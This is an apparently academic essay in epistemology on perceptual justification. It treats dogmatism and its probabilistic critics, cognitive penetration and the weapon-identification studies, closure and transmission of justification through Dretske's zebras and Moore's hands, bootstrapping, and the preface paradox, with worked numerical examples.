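Other philosophers have tried to remove the ceiling by changing the mathematics. According to Moretti, Pryor proposed in 2007 that a person's confidence in "A or B" may be greater than her confidence in A plus her confidence in B, even when A and B cannot both be true. Someone who knows nothing about the lighting could then have little confidence in either the trick or its absence, which ordinary probabilities do not allow. In the same year, Brian Weatherson replaced single probabilities with ranges. He also changed the rule for updating them, because under the standard rule the look lowers the probability of "no trick" from any starting point in the range. In *Probability and Scepticism* (2014), Weatherson argues that anyone who thinks we know from evidence that we are not brains in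 vats must accept that people sometimes learn in ways the standard rule does not describe.

These proposals have some motivation apart from saving dogmatism. Kung's *On having no reason* describes someone who treats every outcome of a card game as equally likely because she has no idea how the game works. She then learns the rules and finds that the outcomes are in fact equally likely. Her probabilities have not changed, but she now has a reason for them. If the same probability can reflect either known odds or ignorance, a change in probability may be a poor guide to whether someone has gained a reason.

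Jehle and Weatherson change the logic instead. In their own proof, they assume that the wall either looks red or does not. The proof fails in intuitionistic logic, in which not every statement of the form "p or not p" is a theorem, and a look can then raise the probability of "if it looks red, it is red" from almost nothing to 1. They add that the woman does not have to accept this logic, as long as she is not certain that it is wrong. But they establish the rise with a special example, in which the agent gives the trick zero probability even before the look, although she also gives little probability to its denial. It would also be surprising if a person's right to believe that a wall is red depended on her doubts about classical logic. Martin Smith argues that White's objection survives the change of logic.

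A more promising reply is that White uses the wrong evidence in his calculation. He treats the woman as learning "the wall looks red to me". The trick predicts that, so its probability rises. But a dogmatist thinks the experience also gives her justification for "the wall is red", which the trick contradicts. Moretti argues that an experience and a belief about that experience can therefore support different claims. Miller, in *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist*, proposes that she revise her probability for "the wall is red" directly, using Richard Jeffrey's rule, which lets a person become more confident of something without becoming certain of it.

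In the example, suppose she is sure that the wall looks red, and the experience makes it rational for her to be 0.995 confident that it is red. The probability of the trick then falls from 0.01 to 0.005, and the ceiling of 0.99 no longer limits her confidence. This is consistent with Bayes' rule but does not follow from it, because the 0.995 has to come from outside the calculation. A dogmatist who relies on this reply still has to say how much confidence an experience justifies.

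White responds to the distinction between the experience and the belief about it. He thinks that if the woman notices that the wall looks red to her, she should become less confident that there is no trick, and that the same must surely be true if she doesn't think about how things look. Moretti accepts the first claim and rejects the second, which makes a little introspection matter more than it should. On his view, a woman who simply sees the wall gains a reason to deny the trick, but if she reflects that the wall looks red to her, she has less reason to deny it than she had before she looked.

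The size of the boost also matters in practice. Suppose the original figures are real frequencies, so that out of every 100 walls she looks at, 19 are red and one is white under a red lamp. Of the 20 that look red, one will be white. If she is 0.995 confident each time that the wall is red, she will be wrong ten times as often as she expects. Dogmatists can agree that she should not be so confident if she knows these frequencies, since they would act as a defeater, just as the poor lighting did for Pollock's agent. So the two sides should mostly agree about a perceiver who has good statistics, but they differ about one who has none.

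### When the perceiver knows very little

Suppose someone wakes in a strange room, remembering nothing about lamps or how rooms are usually lit, and sees a wall that looks red. On Pollock's rule, with the strength used above, she can be 99% confident that it is red. She might become less confident as she learned more, for instance that she was in a photographer's darkroom. This is reasonable up to a point, since she can hardly take account of lamps she doesn't know about. But the rule does not lower her initial confidence to reflect her ignorance, and a designer might worry about a robot that was confident about colours only because nobody had told it about coloured light.

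On White's view, she needs independent justification for denying the trick, and it isn't clear where she would get it. If she treats a red wall, a trick and a wall that does not look red as equally likely, the wall's looking red raises the probability that it is red from a third to a half, which is not enough to justify believing that it is. If Kung is right, even the half is not well founded, because the starting probabilities expressed only her ignorance. Wright can allow her more. If she is entitled to take it for granted that nothing is misleading her, she may believe that the wall is red on much the same terms as anyone else. But an entitlement that rests on no evidence does not obviously provide a definite probability, so it is hard to say what is the most confidence she could justifiably have. Silins's default justification has the same difficulty.

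For a reliabilist, one look may justify her belief as fully as it would an expert's, despite her ignorance, if her eyes are good and the room is normally lit. If the room has a red lamp, the answer depends on whether we ask how reliable her eyes are in general or in that room. Burge's view has a similar consequence, since he too lets warrant depend partly on facts she may know nothing about. On either view, she may be unable to tell how much her look supports, though someone who had tested her eyesight and inspected the lamp could estimate it well.

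Gupta would grant her the least justification. Her experience justifies her in believing that the wall is red if she is entitled to a view of the world on which rooms are normally lit and her eyes work, but she may not yet be. She would do better to open the door, let in daylight and look again.

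## Checking whether prior belief has already shaped the experience

Suppose the woman went to bed expecting rain, and in the morning this expectation made a dark but dry road look wet to her. She might then take the look of the road as confirming her expectation. Philosophers call it cognitive penetration when a person's beliefs, hopes, fears or moods change how something looks to her, even though the thing itself and the viewing conditions stay the same.

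The best-known example is in Siegel's *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification* (2011). Jill believes, for no good reason, that Jack is angry with her. When she sees him, his face looks angry to her only because of this belief. She takes his expression as further evidence and becomes surer that he is angry. Siegel compares this to gossip in which Jill tells Jack something, he forgets where he heard it, and he soon tells it back to her. She would be silly to treat him as a second source.

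*Inferentialism and Cognitive Penetration of Perception*, by Lyons, retells a similar example from Peter Markie. Gus, an experienced prospector, and Virgil, a novice, look at the same rock, and it looks like gold to both. Gus sees it that way because of his expertise, and Virgil because he badly wants to find gold. Most people think Gus has good reason to believe that the rock is gold and Virgil doesn't.

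Siegel's definition excludes cases where a belief only affects where someone looks or what she attends to. A moth expert finds moths on tree bark where a novice sees none, but this may be because she knows where to look. Siegel also lists ways a sceptic might redescribe an apparent case. A depressed person who says that everything looks grey may be wrong about his own experience, or his experience may be normal and his mood may affect only what he concludes from it. The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If Jill's experience was accurate but she jumped to a conclusion, she can correct herself by attending more carefully to how Jack's face looks. If her belief has changed how his face looks, attending more carefully will not help.

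### Counting the same belief twice

Suppose a woman expects a lamp post to be 10 metres away. Her expectations about such distances have a standard deviation of 2 metres, meaning roughly that they are usually within 2 metres of the truth. From sight alone, she would estimate 14 metres, also with a standard deviation of 2. Since the two sources are equally reliable, her best estimate is halfway between them, at 12 metres. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, falls from 4 for each source to 2 for the combined estimate.

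Now suppose that her visual system has already combined the two, so that the lamp post looks 12 metres away. She doesn't know this, and she combines the look with her expectation again. The rule is to weight each figure by 1 divided by its variance:

estimate = (12 × 1/2 + 10 × 1/4) ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 11.33

variance = 1 ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 1.33

Her estimate is now too close to what she expected, because her expectation has twice the weight of the measurement. She is also overconfident. If she made many estimates this way, her average squared error would be about 2.22, above the 1.33 she claims and worse than the 2 she would have had by trusting the look alone. If she added her expectation once more, her estimate would be 11 metres, with a claimed variance of 1. Each repetition moves her estimate closer to 10 metres and makes her more certain, although she has learned nothing new.

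In another of Siegel's cases, the experience may provide even less evidence than the measurement did. Jack has left Jill an angry note, so she has good reason to think he is angry. But her belief would now make him look angry to her whatever his expression was. He is therefore equally likely to look angry to her whether or not he is angry (a likelihood ratio of 1), so seeing him should leave her exactly as confident as the note made her.

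A weaker influence lowers the ratio without removing all the evidence. Suppose an unbiased observer would see Jack's face as angry 80% of the time when he is angry and 4% of the time when he is not, a ratio of 20. For Jill the figures are 90% and 45%, a ratio of 2. If the odds that Jack is angry were 1 to 4 beforehand, the unbiased observer can be 83% confident that he is angry after seeing his face as angry. Jill should be only 33% confident, but she will also arrive at 83% if she assumes she sees faces as other people do.

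### When the influence helps

An experience is not faulty just because prior belief influenced it. In the lamp post example, letting the expectation affect the experience halved the variance, and the error arose only when the woman used the expectation a second time. In the standard example from vision, the shading on a bump lit from above can look the same as the shading on a dent lit from below. The visual system resolves the ambiguity by assuming that light comes from above, as it usually does.

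Such an assumption can also mislead people in unusual conditions. Payne, Shimizu and Jacoby (2005), in *Mental control and visual illusions*, describe a prominent explanation of the Müller-Lyer illusion that involves one. One line has ends like those at the far corner of a room, and the other has ends like those at the near corner of a table. On this explanation, the visual system corrects for the apparent difference in distance, so the "far" line looks longer. The correction would be right for most real corners but is wrong for lines on flat paper.

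Helton (2015), in *Two Worlds, One Mind*, cites evidence that people who grew up around fewer sharp corners do not experience the illusion, though knowing about it does not remove it for those who do. So an assumption may depend on a person's upbringing even if her current beliefs cannot change it.

Training can also improve what people see. Siegel suggests that an X-ray may look different to a radiologist, who can then get more information from it than a novice. Holdier (2020), in *Perceptual Characterization*, would separate such cases from cognitive penetration. He discusses a man who gradually learns to recognise pine trees while helping to cut them down, and calls this perceptual learning because it took slow training on real pine trees. But slow training can also introduce errors, since someone who had learned from mislabelled trees would see other trees as pines.

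### Evidence from hurried decisions

Whether beliefs change what people see is disputed. Firestone (2019), in *Précis of "Cognition does not affect perception"*, quotes a 2012 paper that described it as a "generally accepted concept that people tend to see what they want to see". Some of the most discussed evidence for such effects involves people misidentifying weapons.

In 2001 Keith Payne reported experiments in which people briefly saw a Black or a White face, followed by a gun or a tool, and had to identify the object. Under time pressure, they mistook a tool for a gun more often after a Black face than after a White one. Laukenmann writes in a dissertation on the subject that researchers have reliably replicated the effect but still disagree about its cause. The tool may have looked like a gun, or participants may have seen a tool and pressed the wrong key.

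Payne and two colleagues tested these explanations in 2005. In each of two experiments, 33 undergraduates saw a face for a fifth of a second and then an object for a tenth of a second, before a pattern of dots covered it. They had half a second to answer. In the first experiment, after a Black face, they called 11% of tools guns and 6% of guns tools. After a White face, the figures were 9% and 8%. They then rated their confidence without time pressure. If the tools had looked like guns, the students should have been as confident in those mistakes as in their correct answers. Instead, they were very confident when right and had almost no confidence when wrong. A statistical model using only these ratings could correctly classify 97% of the answers as right or wrong.

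In the second experiment, participants identified each object again at their own pace. Their second answers were almost all correct, and the remaining errors showed no racial pattern. Since they had not seen the object again, they must have seen it well enough the first time. Payne and colleagues concluded that stereotypes had interfered with the response. They compared this to reading out the word "red" when asked to name the blue ink it is printed in.

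A later test by Correll, Wittenbrink and colleagues, reported in *Stereotypic Vision* (2015), had a different result. They suspected that Payne's pictures were too clear for stereotypes to affect how people saw them, so they showed 58 non-Black participants Black and White men in realistic, cluttered scenes. Each man held either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone, and was visible for 175 milliseconds. Participants had to decide quickly whether to "shoot", and then decided again with no time limit. Their second decisions were more accurate but about as racially biased. They still shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed White men, and more often failed to shoot armed White men than armed Black men.

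This is evidence that hurried key-pressing doesn't explain all of the bias, but it doesn't show that phones looked like guns. Someone who couldn't make out the object still had to choose, and might have guessed from a stereotype. Confidence ratings like those in the 2005 experiment would help, since someone guessing should be less sure than someone to whom the phone looked like a gun.

Another experiment by Correll and colleagues tracked where participants were looking. When they responded to an armed Black man, their gaze was on average 2.03 degrees away from the gun, compared with 1.41 degrees for an armed White man. They seem to have needed a less clear view of the gun when the man matched the stereotype. On Siegel's narrow definition, this would not be cognitive penetration, since participants had not looked equally directly at the gun in both cases. They may simply have stopped gathering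 evidence too soon.

Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, make a similar criticism of the whole field. They conclude that none of the hundreds of studies claiming such effects provides compelling evidence that beliefs or desires change perception itself, and that each falls into at least one of a small number of traps. They argue that many of the reported effects concern judgement or memory. For example, people who know that bananas are yellow may say that a grey banana looks slightly yellow, either because it looks that way to them or because their knowledge influences how they describe it.

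The evidence that expectations affect people's answers is therefore much better than the evidence that they affect how things look. This distinction matters a great deal for theories of vision, but less for someone deciding how far to trust a witness who says she saw a gun, because the stereotype may already have influenced her report either way. If the listener then uses the same stereotype to conclude that the suspect was probably armed, he is counting it twice.

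### Can an experience be irrational?

Epistemologists can ask what Jill should believe even if no real person is quite like her. In *Symposium on The Rationality of Perception*, Siegel argues that experiences themselves can be rational or irrational, and that an experience can be the conclusion of an inference. An inference is bad if it starts from unjustified beliefs or reaches its conclusion improperly, and she thinks experiences can go wrong in the same ways. Seeing a jar of mustard in the fridge ordinarily gives a person good reason to believe that it is there. Jill's experience gives her less reason because it comes from an unfounded fear or suspicion. Siegel thinks the experience can be irrational without Jill being to blame, just as someone can try hard at a logic puzzle and still reason badly.

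On this view, Jill's experience provided less justification in the first place, so nothing has to defeat that justification. Siegel can therefore explain cases in which Jill has no idea that her belief is affecting what she sees.

Markie instead separates the sensation of a small, shiny, yellowish thing from the further impression that it is gold. Gus has learned how gold looks, so for him the sensation is good evidence for the impression. Virgil hasn't learned this, and his impression comes from his wish to find gold. This explains the prospectors well, but it is harder to apply to Jill, who may read faces well when she isn't worried about Jack.

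Lyons objects that Siegel has not said which resemblances to bad reasoning matter. She once compared Jill to people who keep a belief after learning that their reasons for it were bad, but Jill has learned no such thing. Lyons thinks Jill's case is closer to ordinary memory, in which believing something at one time leads a person to believe it later, and nobody thinks memory is irrational for that reason.

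Lyons gives the example of two hikers who believe, for no good reason, that the woods are full of snakes. One hiker's belief makes her visual system check for snakes more often, without lowering the standard for recognising one. The other's belief lowers that standard, so sticks and roots start to look like snakes. Suppose there are 10 snakes and 90 sticks along the path. A hiker with no expectations notices four snakes and mistakes one stick for a snake. Both of Lyons's hikers notice eight snakes, but the first mistakes one stick for a snake and the second mistakes 36.

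| Hiker | Snakes noticed, of 10 | Sticks mistaken, of 90 | Share of sightings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expectation | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Checks more often | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| Lowers the standard | 8 | 36 | 18% |

Both expectant hikers began with the same unjustified belief, and it influenced what each of them saw. Yet the first seems justified in believing that she sees a snake, and the second does not. Lyons adds that the second hiker would be no better justified if she had excellent reasons for expecting snakes. In an ordinary inference, by contrast, the quality of the premises greatly affects whether the conclusion is justified.

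Lyons therefore prefers a reliabilist account, on which cognitive penetration is bad when, and because, it makes a person less reliable. Siegel, in *(Ir)rational perception*, accepts that reliabilists can try to explain the cases this way. Their explanation depends on what they mean by reliability. If nearly everyone in Jill's office is angry, a belief that makes every face look angry will give her mostly true beliefs, even though she can't tell from how the faces look who is angry. Lyons partly anticipates this problem by also asking whether the influence makes a person more likely to believe something regardless of whether it is true. That test is more useful for judging a single look, and the likelihood ratio measures it.

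Holdier raises a different objection to Siegel, that her account can't explain why the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal. Helton argues that anyone who holds a belief must be able to revise it in response to strong evidence, whereas some experiences do not change in this way. Siegel could reply that she is assessing how an experience came about, and that a conclusion may rest on bad reasoning even if the person can no longer give it up.

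### What a dogmatist can say

Dogmatism seems to imply that Jill's experience justifies her belief, at least while she has no reason to suspect the influence. In a passage from 2000 that Siegel quotes, Pryor briefly discussed how believing that something is a carrot might make it look more orange. He took this to concern how a person comes to have an experience, whereas he was asking what she may believe once she has it. Lyons says that Huemer, Chris Tucker and Richard Fumerton accept the consequence that Jill's belief is as well justified as it would have been without the influence.

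This is more plausible if we imagine two women who are exactly like Jill in everything they could notice about themselves. One sees a man who really is angry, and her beliefs don't affect how he looks to her. The other sees an angry face only because of her earlier belief. It seems unfair to require them to respond differently. A dogmatist can say that the second woman is justified in trusting her eyes, and that our unease about her case comes from some other fault. Her earlier belief may have been careless, for example, or she may not know that the man is angry even if she is justified in believing it.

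Siegel considers a comparison with someone who has an experience of a red cube because of a random jolt to the brain. A dogmatist would say that this person is justified in believing that a cube is there. Siegel replies that vanity, confusion and dogma are not much like random jolts, because we often hold people responsible for them. Her case of the angry note seems to me harder for the dogmatist, because Jill had good evidence for her earlier belief, and still the look of Jack's face seems to add nothing to it.

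The two sides disagree less about a case where Jill learns that Jack looks angry to her only because she already believed, without good reason, that he was. She then has an undercutting defeater. Dogmatists can accept this, and they can say the same of anyone who deliberately makes himself see what he wants to see. The two sides still disagree about a perceiver who has no way of knowing about the influence. Whichever side is right about that perceiver's justification, an evaluator who knows about the influence should not treat the perceiver's experience as new evidence.

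### Two checks from outside

An evaluator can start by asking whether the experience would have been different without the belief. Would Jack still have looked angry to Jill if she had thought he was in a good mood? The test is imperfect, as Siegel notes, because without that belief she might have had some other belief or mood with the same effect. The evaluator also has to allow for helpful influences. Without her training, a radiologist would not have seen the tumour, but this is no reason to distrust her. The evaluator can therefore also ask whether the thing would have looked the same if the belief had been false. Jill would still have seen anger if Jack's face had been calm, but a good radiologist would not have seen a tumour in a healthy lung.

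Seeing what one expects to see is not suspicious in itself. Siegel rejects, as too strict, a rule that an experience cannot by itself justify a belief the person already held. People who expect to find chairs in a classroom can still learn by looking that the chairs are there.

Perceivers often have trouble running these checks on themselves. An overconfident performer who sees only approving faces may not know that he is overconfident. Trying to set a bias aside can also fail. In *Best laid plans* (2002), an earlier study using the weapon task, drawing attention to race strengthened the stereotype's influence even when the aim was to avoid it. A better method is to ask someone who doesn't know what the perceiver expected. Siegel mentions studies in which even the statistician doesn't know which hypothesis the data are meant to test. Researchers can ask a similar question about vision-language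 models, AI systems that answer questions about images, because their answers may be based on what such images usually show.

The evaluator should also look for a second source that the belief could not have influenced. Jill could ask a colleague who has not heard her say that Jack is angry. Another glance at Jack, or the opinion of a friend she has already told, could be shaped by the same belief. The woman who expected rain could go outside and touch the road.

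Suppose the lamp post looks 12 metres away, with a variance of 2, because the woman's expectation has already affected how it looks. A friend who has not heard her guess then measures the distance as 14 metres, with a variance of 4. Combining the two gives 12.67 metres with a variance of 1.33. She claimed the same variance when she counted her expectation twice, but now her friend's measurement supports it.

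## Drawing deductive consequences

Once the woman has justification for believing that the street is wet, she can deduce any number of further propositions. If the street is wet, then something is wet, the street is not dry and dusty, it is not a dry street coated in varnish, and there is a material world with at least one street in it. She presumably has some right to believe all of these. But it would be odd to say that she learned them all by looking, since nobody learns that there is a material world by looking at a wet street.

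Closure and transmission are easy to confuse. According to closure, anyone who has justification for believing a premise, and knows that it entails a conclusion, also has justification for believing the conclusion. Transmission is stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) defines it as requiring that the person has justification for the conclusion *because* they have justification for the premise and know what it entails. Under closure, they may already have had justification for the conclusion or got it from somewhere else.

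Both often hold. In one of the entry's examples, Jones ate a large risotto of poisonous toadstools three hours ago. This is evidence that he has absorbed a lethal dose, which entails that he will soon die. We don't need a separate reason to expect his death before concluding that the dose was lethal, so the justification transmits to the conclusion that he will soon die.

### The zebra at the zoo

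Dretske gave the best-known case against closure in 1970, in *Epistemic Operators*. A father takes his son to the zoo, sees striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras", and tells the boy that they are zebras. Most people would say that he knows this. If the animals are zebras, they are not mules that the zoo has cleverly disguised as zebras. But Dretske thinks the father doesn't know that they are not disguised mules, because his evidence was how the animals looked, and disguised mules would look the same. On this view, the father doesn't know something that he can see follows from what he knows.

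Dretske held that knowledge requires reasons that a person would not have if the belief were false. Robert Nozick later proposed a similar condition, and closure fails on both accounts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Closure Principle* explains. If the animals were not zebras, the pen would probably hold something that looked different, and the father would not believe that they were zebras, but if they were disguised mules, he would still believe that they were not disguised mules.

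This view has the awkward consequence that the father should be willing to say, "Those are zebras, but I don't know whether they are painted mules." Vogel replies in *Are There Counterexamples to the Closure Principle?* that the father does know they are not painted mules, because he knows that zoos generally exhibit real animals and that disguising a mule would be a lot of trouble. Vogel adds that the father also needs this background knowledge to know that the animals are zebras. Someone who stops by the road in ranch country and sees a striped, horse-like animal in a pen may not know that it is a zebra, even though it looks as much like one as the animal in the zoo does. Stine (1976) agrees that a visitor to an ordinary zoo knows she is not looking at a painted mule, but thinks she needs no particular evidence for this, because she does not have to take the possibility of a disguise seriously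 there.

To see what looking contributes, suppose that of 1,000 pens a visitor might come to, 600 hold a zebra, 399 hold an ordinary mule and one holds a mule disguised as a zebra. The animal she sees looks like a zebra, so she could be at any of 601 pens.

| Proposition | Before she looks | After she looks |
|---|---|---|
| It is a zebra | 60% | 99.83% |
| It is not a mule | 60% | 99.83% |
| It is not a disguised mule | 99.90% | 99.83% |

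The animal's look strongly supports "it is not a mule" but slightly lowers the probability of "it is not a disguised mule", as White's calculation predicts. So Dretske was right that the look is no evidence against a disguise. But the rarity of disguises still gives the visitor an excellent reason to rule one out, as it did before she looked. Evidence can raise the probability of a premise without raising the probability of what the premise entails, even though the entailed claim is always at least as probable as the premise.

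The look can support "it is not a mule" without supporting "it is not a disguised mule". This may seem impossible, because the second claim is weaker. In *Closure and Transmission Again*, Wright (2022) says that this thought persuaded him for about a decade that the zebra argument might transmit justification after all. He now rejects that reasoning, and the table supports his rejection.

Pryor gives a simpler example in *Quel est le problème de l'argument de Moore ?*, a French translation of a 2004 paper. You think it 80% likely that Clio's pet is a dog, and then you learn that it has no hair. This makes it more likely that the pet is an American Hairless Terrier, which is a kind of dog, but less likely that it is a dog at all, since it could well be a fish or a bird.

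### Why transmission fails

Wright's explanation is that people sometimes need to accept the conclusion before they can use the evidence for the premise. Jessica and Jocelyn are identical twins who dress alike. A neighbour who knows that Jocelyn is out of town sees a girl who looks exactly like Jessica, and concludes that she is Jessica. It follows that she is not Jocelyn. But the neighbour can't treat the girl's appearance as a further reason to think she is not Jocelyn, because without knowing that Jocelyn was away, he could have concluded only that the girl was one of the twins.

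He generalises this into a test. A person is open-minded about something if she has no opinion on it and thinks she has no basis for one yet, but would accept evidence either way. If being open-minded about an argument's conclusion would require her to be open-minded about whether her evidence supports the premise, the argument gives her no reason to believe the conclusion.

The result depends on the evidence. If the neighbour had read the name "Jessica" in the girl's passport, he could have worked out that she wasn't Jocelyn without knowing where Jocelyn was. It also depends on the perceiver. Wright imagines a mediocre birdwatcher who can recognise a willow warbler only if he is already confident that the bird is not a chiffchaff, a very similar species. He can't use the bird's appearance to rule out a chiffchaff, though an expert who can tell the two apart by sight could.

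Transmission can also fail because the evidence supports the conclusion directly. In an example from *(Anti-)Sceptics Simple and Subtle* (Wright 2002), someone sees a player kick the ball into the net and his team-mates congratulate him. She concludes that he has scored, which entails that a game of football is taking place. But the scene would be evidence of a game even if she had seen an official flag for an infringement and doubted that the goal would stand, so inferring the game from the goal adds no support. If she is near a film studio and knows that the scene is just as likely to be staged, she needs evidence that the game is real, such as a bystander's word, before she can conclude that anyone has scored.

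### Moore's hands

In 1939 G. E. Moore looked at his hands and argued that there were two hands before him, that if hands exist there is an external world, and therefore that there is an external world. The argument is valid and Moore seems to know the premises, yet most people feel that something is wrong with it.

According to *Scepticism as Resistance to Evidence* (Simion, 2024), Dretske holds that Moore knows he has hands, but that this does not mean he knows there is an external world. Wright holds that Moore may have justification for believing both claims, but that his experience of hands gives him no reason to believe there is an external world. He can treat the experience as evidence of hands only if he may already accept that there is a material world and that experience mostly reveals what it is like. Wright compares this to a society that holds practice elections as often as real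 ones. There, seeing Jones put a cross on a ballot paper is no reason to think he has voted unless one has some other reason to think the election is real.

The two diagnoses lead to different replies to a sceptic who says, "You don't know that there is an external world, so you don't know that you have hands." Dretske can grant the premise and deny that the conclusion follows. Someone who keeps closure has to reject the premise. If Wright is right about transmission, she can't do so by pointing to her hands, and Wright himself appeals to entitlement instead.

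His position has since moved closer to Dretske's. In 2002 he doubted that there were any real counterexamples to closure, but by 2022 he thought that closure fails for knowledge. He argues that knowing something takes a specific cognitive achievement, and that no enquiry could establish that there is a material world, because every enquiry about material things presupposes it. In his view, we can rationally trust that there is such a world without knowing it.

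Pryor defends Moore. He thinks Moore's experience of hands justifies him in believing that he has hands, and that this justification does transmit to the belief in an external world. The argument's only failing is that it won't persuade anyone who doubts the external world, because they will also distrust Moore's experience. Pryor's defence depends on the idea that a person's justification can require something to be true without requiring her to have evidence of it. For example, a proof of Pythagoras's theorem justifies a reader in believing the theorem only if she follows it correctly. But the proof alone justifies her belief, and she doesn't also need evidence that she has followed it.

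Simion agrees with Pryor that the justification transmits, but objects to his account of the sceptic. According to Pryor, a sceptic's doubts can prevent her from reasonably believing Moore's conclusion even if those doubts are unjustified. Simion asks why unjustified doubts should prevent this. If a doubt conflicts with what Moore tells her, consistency requires her to give up one of the two, but not specifically the newer one. Simion thinks she ought to give up the doubt.

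Pryor's defence is more plausible for Moore's own conclusion, that there is a material world, than for "I am not a handless brain in a vat with a hallucination of a hand". White's calculation applies to the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis, which predicts the experience of a hand, but not to the bare hypothesis that there is no material world.

### Easy knowledge

In 2002 Stewart Cohen raised a related problem, which he called the problem of easy knowledge. A father and son are shopping for a red table, and the father sees one. The son worries that it might be a white table under red light. "Don't worry," says the father. "It's red, so it isn't white with red light on it." This answer is terrible, but it seems it should be good if justification transmits and if seeing the table justifies the father in believing that it is red, without any prior reason to rule out misleading lighting. Wright (2014),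 in *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)*, treats a red wall and the zebras as examples of the same difficulty.

Vogel had described an even stranger version in 2000. A driver trusts her petrol gauge, which works, but she has no information about whether it is reliable. She sees that it reads "full" and believes that the tank is full. From the reading and her belief about the tank, she infers that the gauge is right this time. After doing this on 50 occasions, she concludes that the gauge is very reliable. Epistemologists call this bootstrapping.

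She has learned nothing about the gauge. If it were stuck or wrong every day, she would still have recorded 50 successes out of 50, because she never compared it with anything else, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If she had sometimes measured the petrol with a dipstick, a broken gauge could have failed the test.

Any theory, including dogmatism and simple forms of reliabilism, faces these problems if it allows a source to justify beliefs before the person has reason to think the source reliable. The problem remains even if a dogmatist denies, as Pryor does, that petrol gauges give immediate justification. The driver could reason the same way about her eyes, noting 50 times that a wall looks red and is red, and concluding that she has excellent colour vision.

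One reply, which Pryor gives in defence of Moore, is that the father's reasoning seems bad only because it can't convince a son who already doubts the lighting. This explains the red table case fairly well but not the case of the driver, who is alone in her car and has no doubts to overcome. Leite (2008), in *Immediate Warrant, Epistemic Responsibility, and Moorean Dogmatism*, instead keeps immediate justification but rejects the reasoning, appealing to what it takes to be a responsible believer. Silins's default justification would also let the father rule out the trick without relying on his look at the table.

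Reliabilists need a different answer, because each of the driver's steps seems reliable. They could use Marc Alspector-Kelly's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. He compares such reasoning to asking someone whether she is sincere. She will say yes whether she is or not, so her answer doesn't show which is true. Likewise, any gauge will pass a check against itself. This seems right, but it means reliabilists have to assess the whole procedure as well as the individual steps.

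Disjunctivists such as John McDowell think that in good cases a person's evidence is that she *sees that* the table is red, which she could not do if the table were white. Duncan Pritchard accepts that she can sometimes use such evidence to rule out a sceptical hypothesis. Wright objects that seeing a red table and being fooled by a white one can feel exactly the same, so she would need a further reason to claim that she sees that the table is red.

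Wright's own view avoids bootstrapping, since he thinks the driver must be entitled to trust her eyes before she can learn anything from them. But his view may still make knowledge too easy to get, because she has this entitlement without having to look at anything.

Mutual support between beliefs doesn't help either. *So, Was Moore Basically Right?* (Wright 2025) describes someone who wonders whether there is time for another coffee before a session at 11. The town clock says 10:51. Given that reading, "it is 10:51" and "the clock is right" support each other, but he can't use the reading to establish both. He needs some independent reason to accept one of them first.

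### Many beliefs at once

Each example so far has a single premise, and a conclusion that follows from a single premise is at least as probable as that premise. With several premises, the risks of error add up. Suppose the woman sees 20 parked cars and, for each one, is 99% sure that it is not a taxi. If her errors are independent, the probability that none of the cars is a taxi is 0.99 to the power 20, or about 82%.

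The conjunction of 100 such beliefs has Pollock's probability of 0.37, but this rises to about 0.90 if each belief has a probability of 0.999. Suppose she will accept a conjunction only if its probability is at least 0.95. She can then join five beliefs at 0.99 or 51 at 0.999, so a small increase in the probability of each belief lets her use about ten times as many together.

There is also a general bound that does not require the errors to be independent:

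chance that at least one belief is false ≤ sum of each belief's chance of being false

To see why, imagine 1,000 glances, each producing the same 50 beliefs, and suppose that each belief is false in one glance. At most 50 glances can contain an error, and fewer will if some errors occur in the same glance. So 50 beliefs at 0.999 have at least a 0.95 chance of all being true, however their errors are related. If she assumes the errors are independent, she can add only one more belief and keep the chance at 0.95 or above.

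A lottery shows that the bound can be reached. If there are 100 tickets and exactly one will win, each ticket has a 0.99 chance of losing and a 0.01 chance of winning. Those 100 risks of 0.01 add up to 1, and the chance that every ticket loses is 0. If 100 beliefs each have a 0.99 chance of being true, the chance that all are true can be anything from 0 to 0.99, depending on how the errors are related.

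In 1965 the logician David Makinson described the preface paradox. An author has good reason to believe every statement in her book. But she knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that this one surely does too. Each of these beliefs seems justified, yet they can't all be true. If the book makes 300 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99, the chance that all are correct is about 5%.

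Kyburg answers that she may believe each claim but not all of them together. This is natural if justified belief requires only a high enough probability, but it means she can't freely combine her beliefs in further arguments. Pollock's example of a pollster suggests that people often need to combine their beliefs in this way. However, the pollster needs only the total to be right, and two errors in opposite directions would leave it unchanged.

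Vogel suggests that some ordinary beliefs resemble beliefs about lottery tickets. Someone who parked her car on a city street a few hours ago seems to know where it is. But hundreds of cars are stolen in American cities every day, and she does not seem to know that hers was not one of them. Vogel denies that even this case refutes closure. Whether or not he is right, the woman at the window is in a better position to know where her car is while she is looking at it than she will be this afternoon.

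Within one glance, errors often have a common cause. Suppose the light is bad in two glances out of every 100. In bad light each of the woman's beliefs has an even chance of being false, and in good light she makes no mistakes. Each belief then has a probability of 0.99, as before. But the chance that 100 such beliefs are all true is about 0.98 instead of 0.37, because all the errors occur in the two glances with bad light.

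The disadvantage is that finding one mistake undermines all her other beliefs. If the errors were independent, learning that she had misjudged the colour of one car would leave each of her other beliefs at 0.99. Here it would show that the light was bad, and each of the others would fall to 0.5. She also could not restore her confidence by noting that her beliefs about the other cars fit together, if she formed them all in the same light.

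### Testing a consequence

Whether a look supports a consequence of a perceptual belief depends on whether the look would still have justified that belief if the consequence had been an open question. About 40% of the pens at the zoo held ordinary mules, so whether the animal was a mule was an open question, and the look settled it. If that 40% had held *disguised* mules instead, every animal would have looked like a zebra, and the visitor could have been only 60% sure that she was looking at one. The look therefore rules out an ordinary mule but not a disguised one.

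A dogmatist may find this rule too strict, because he thinks that a possibility does not undermine the justification a look provides merely by being open. The distinction between good and idle reasons for doubt is useful here because, as Simion argues, a groundless worry does not obviously take away anybody's justification.

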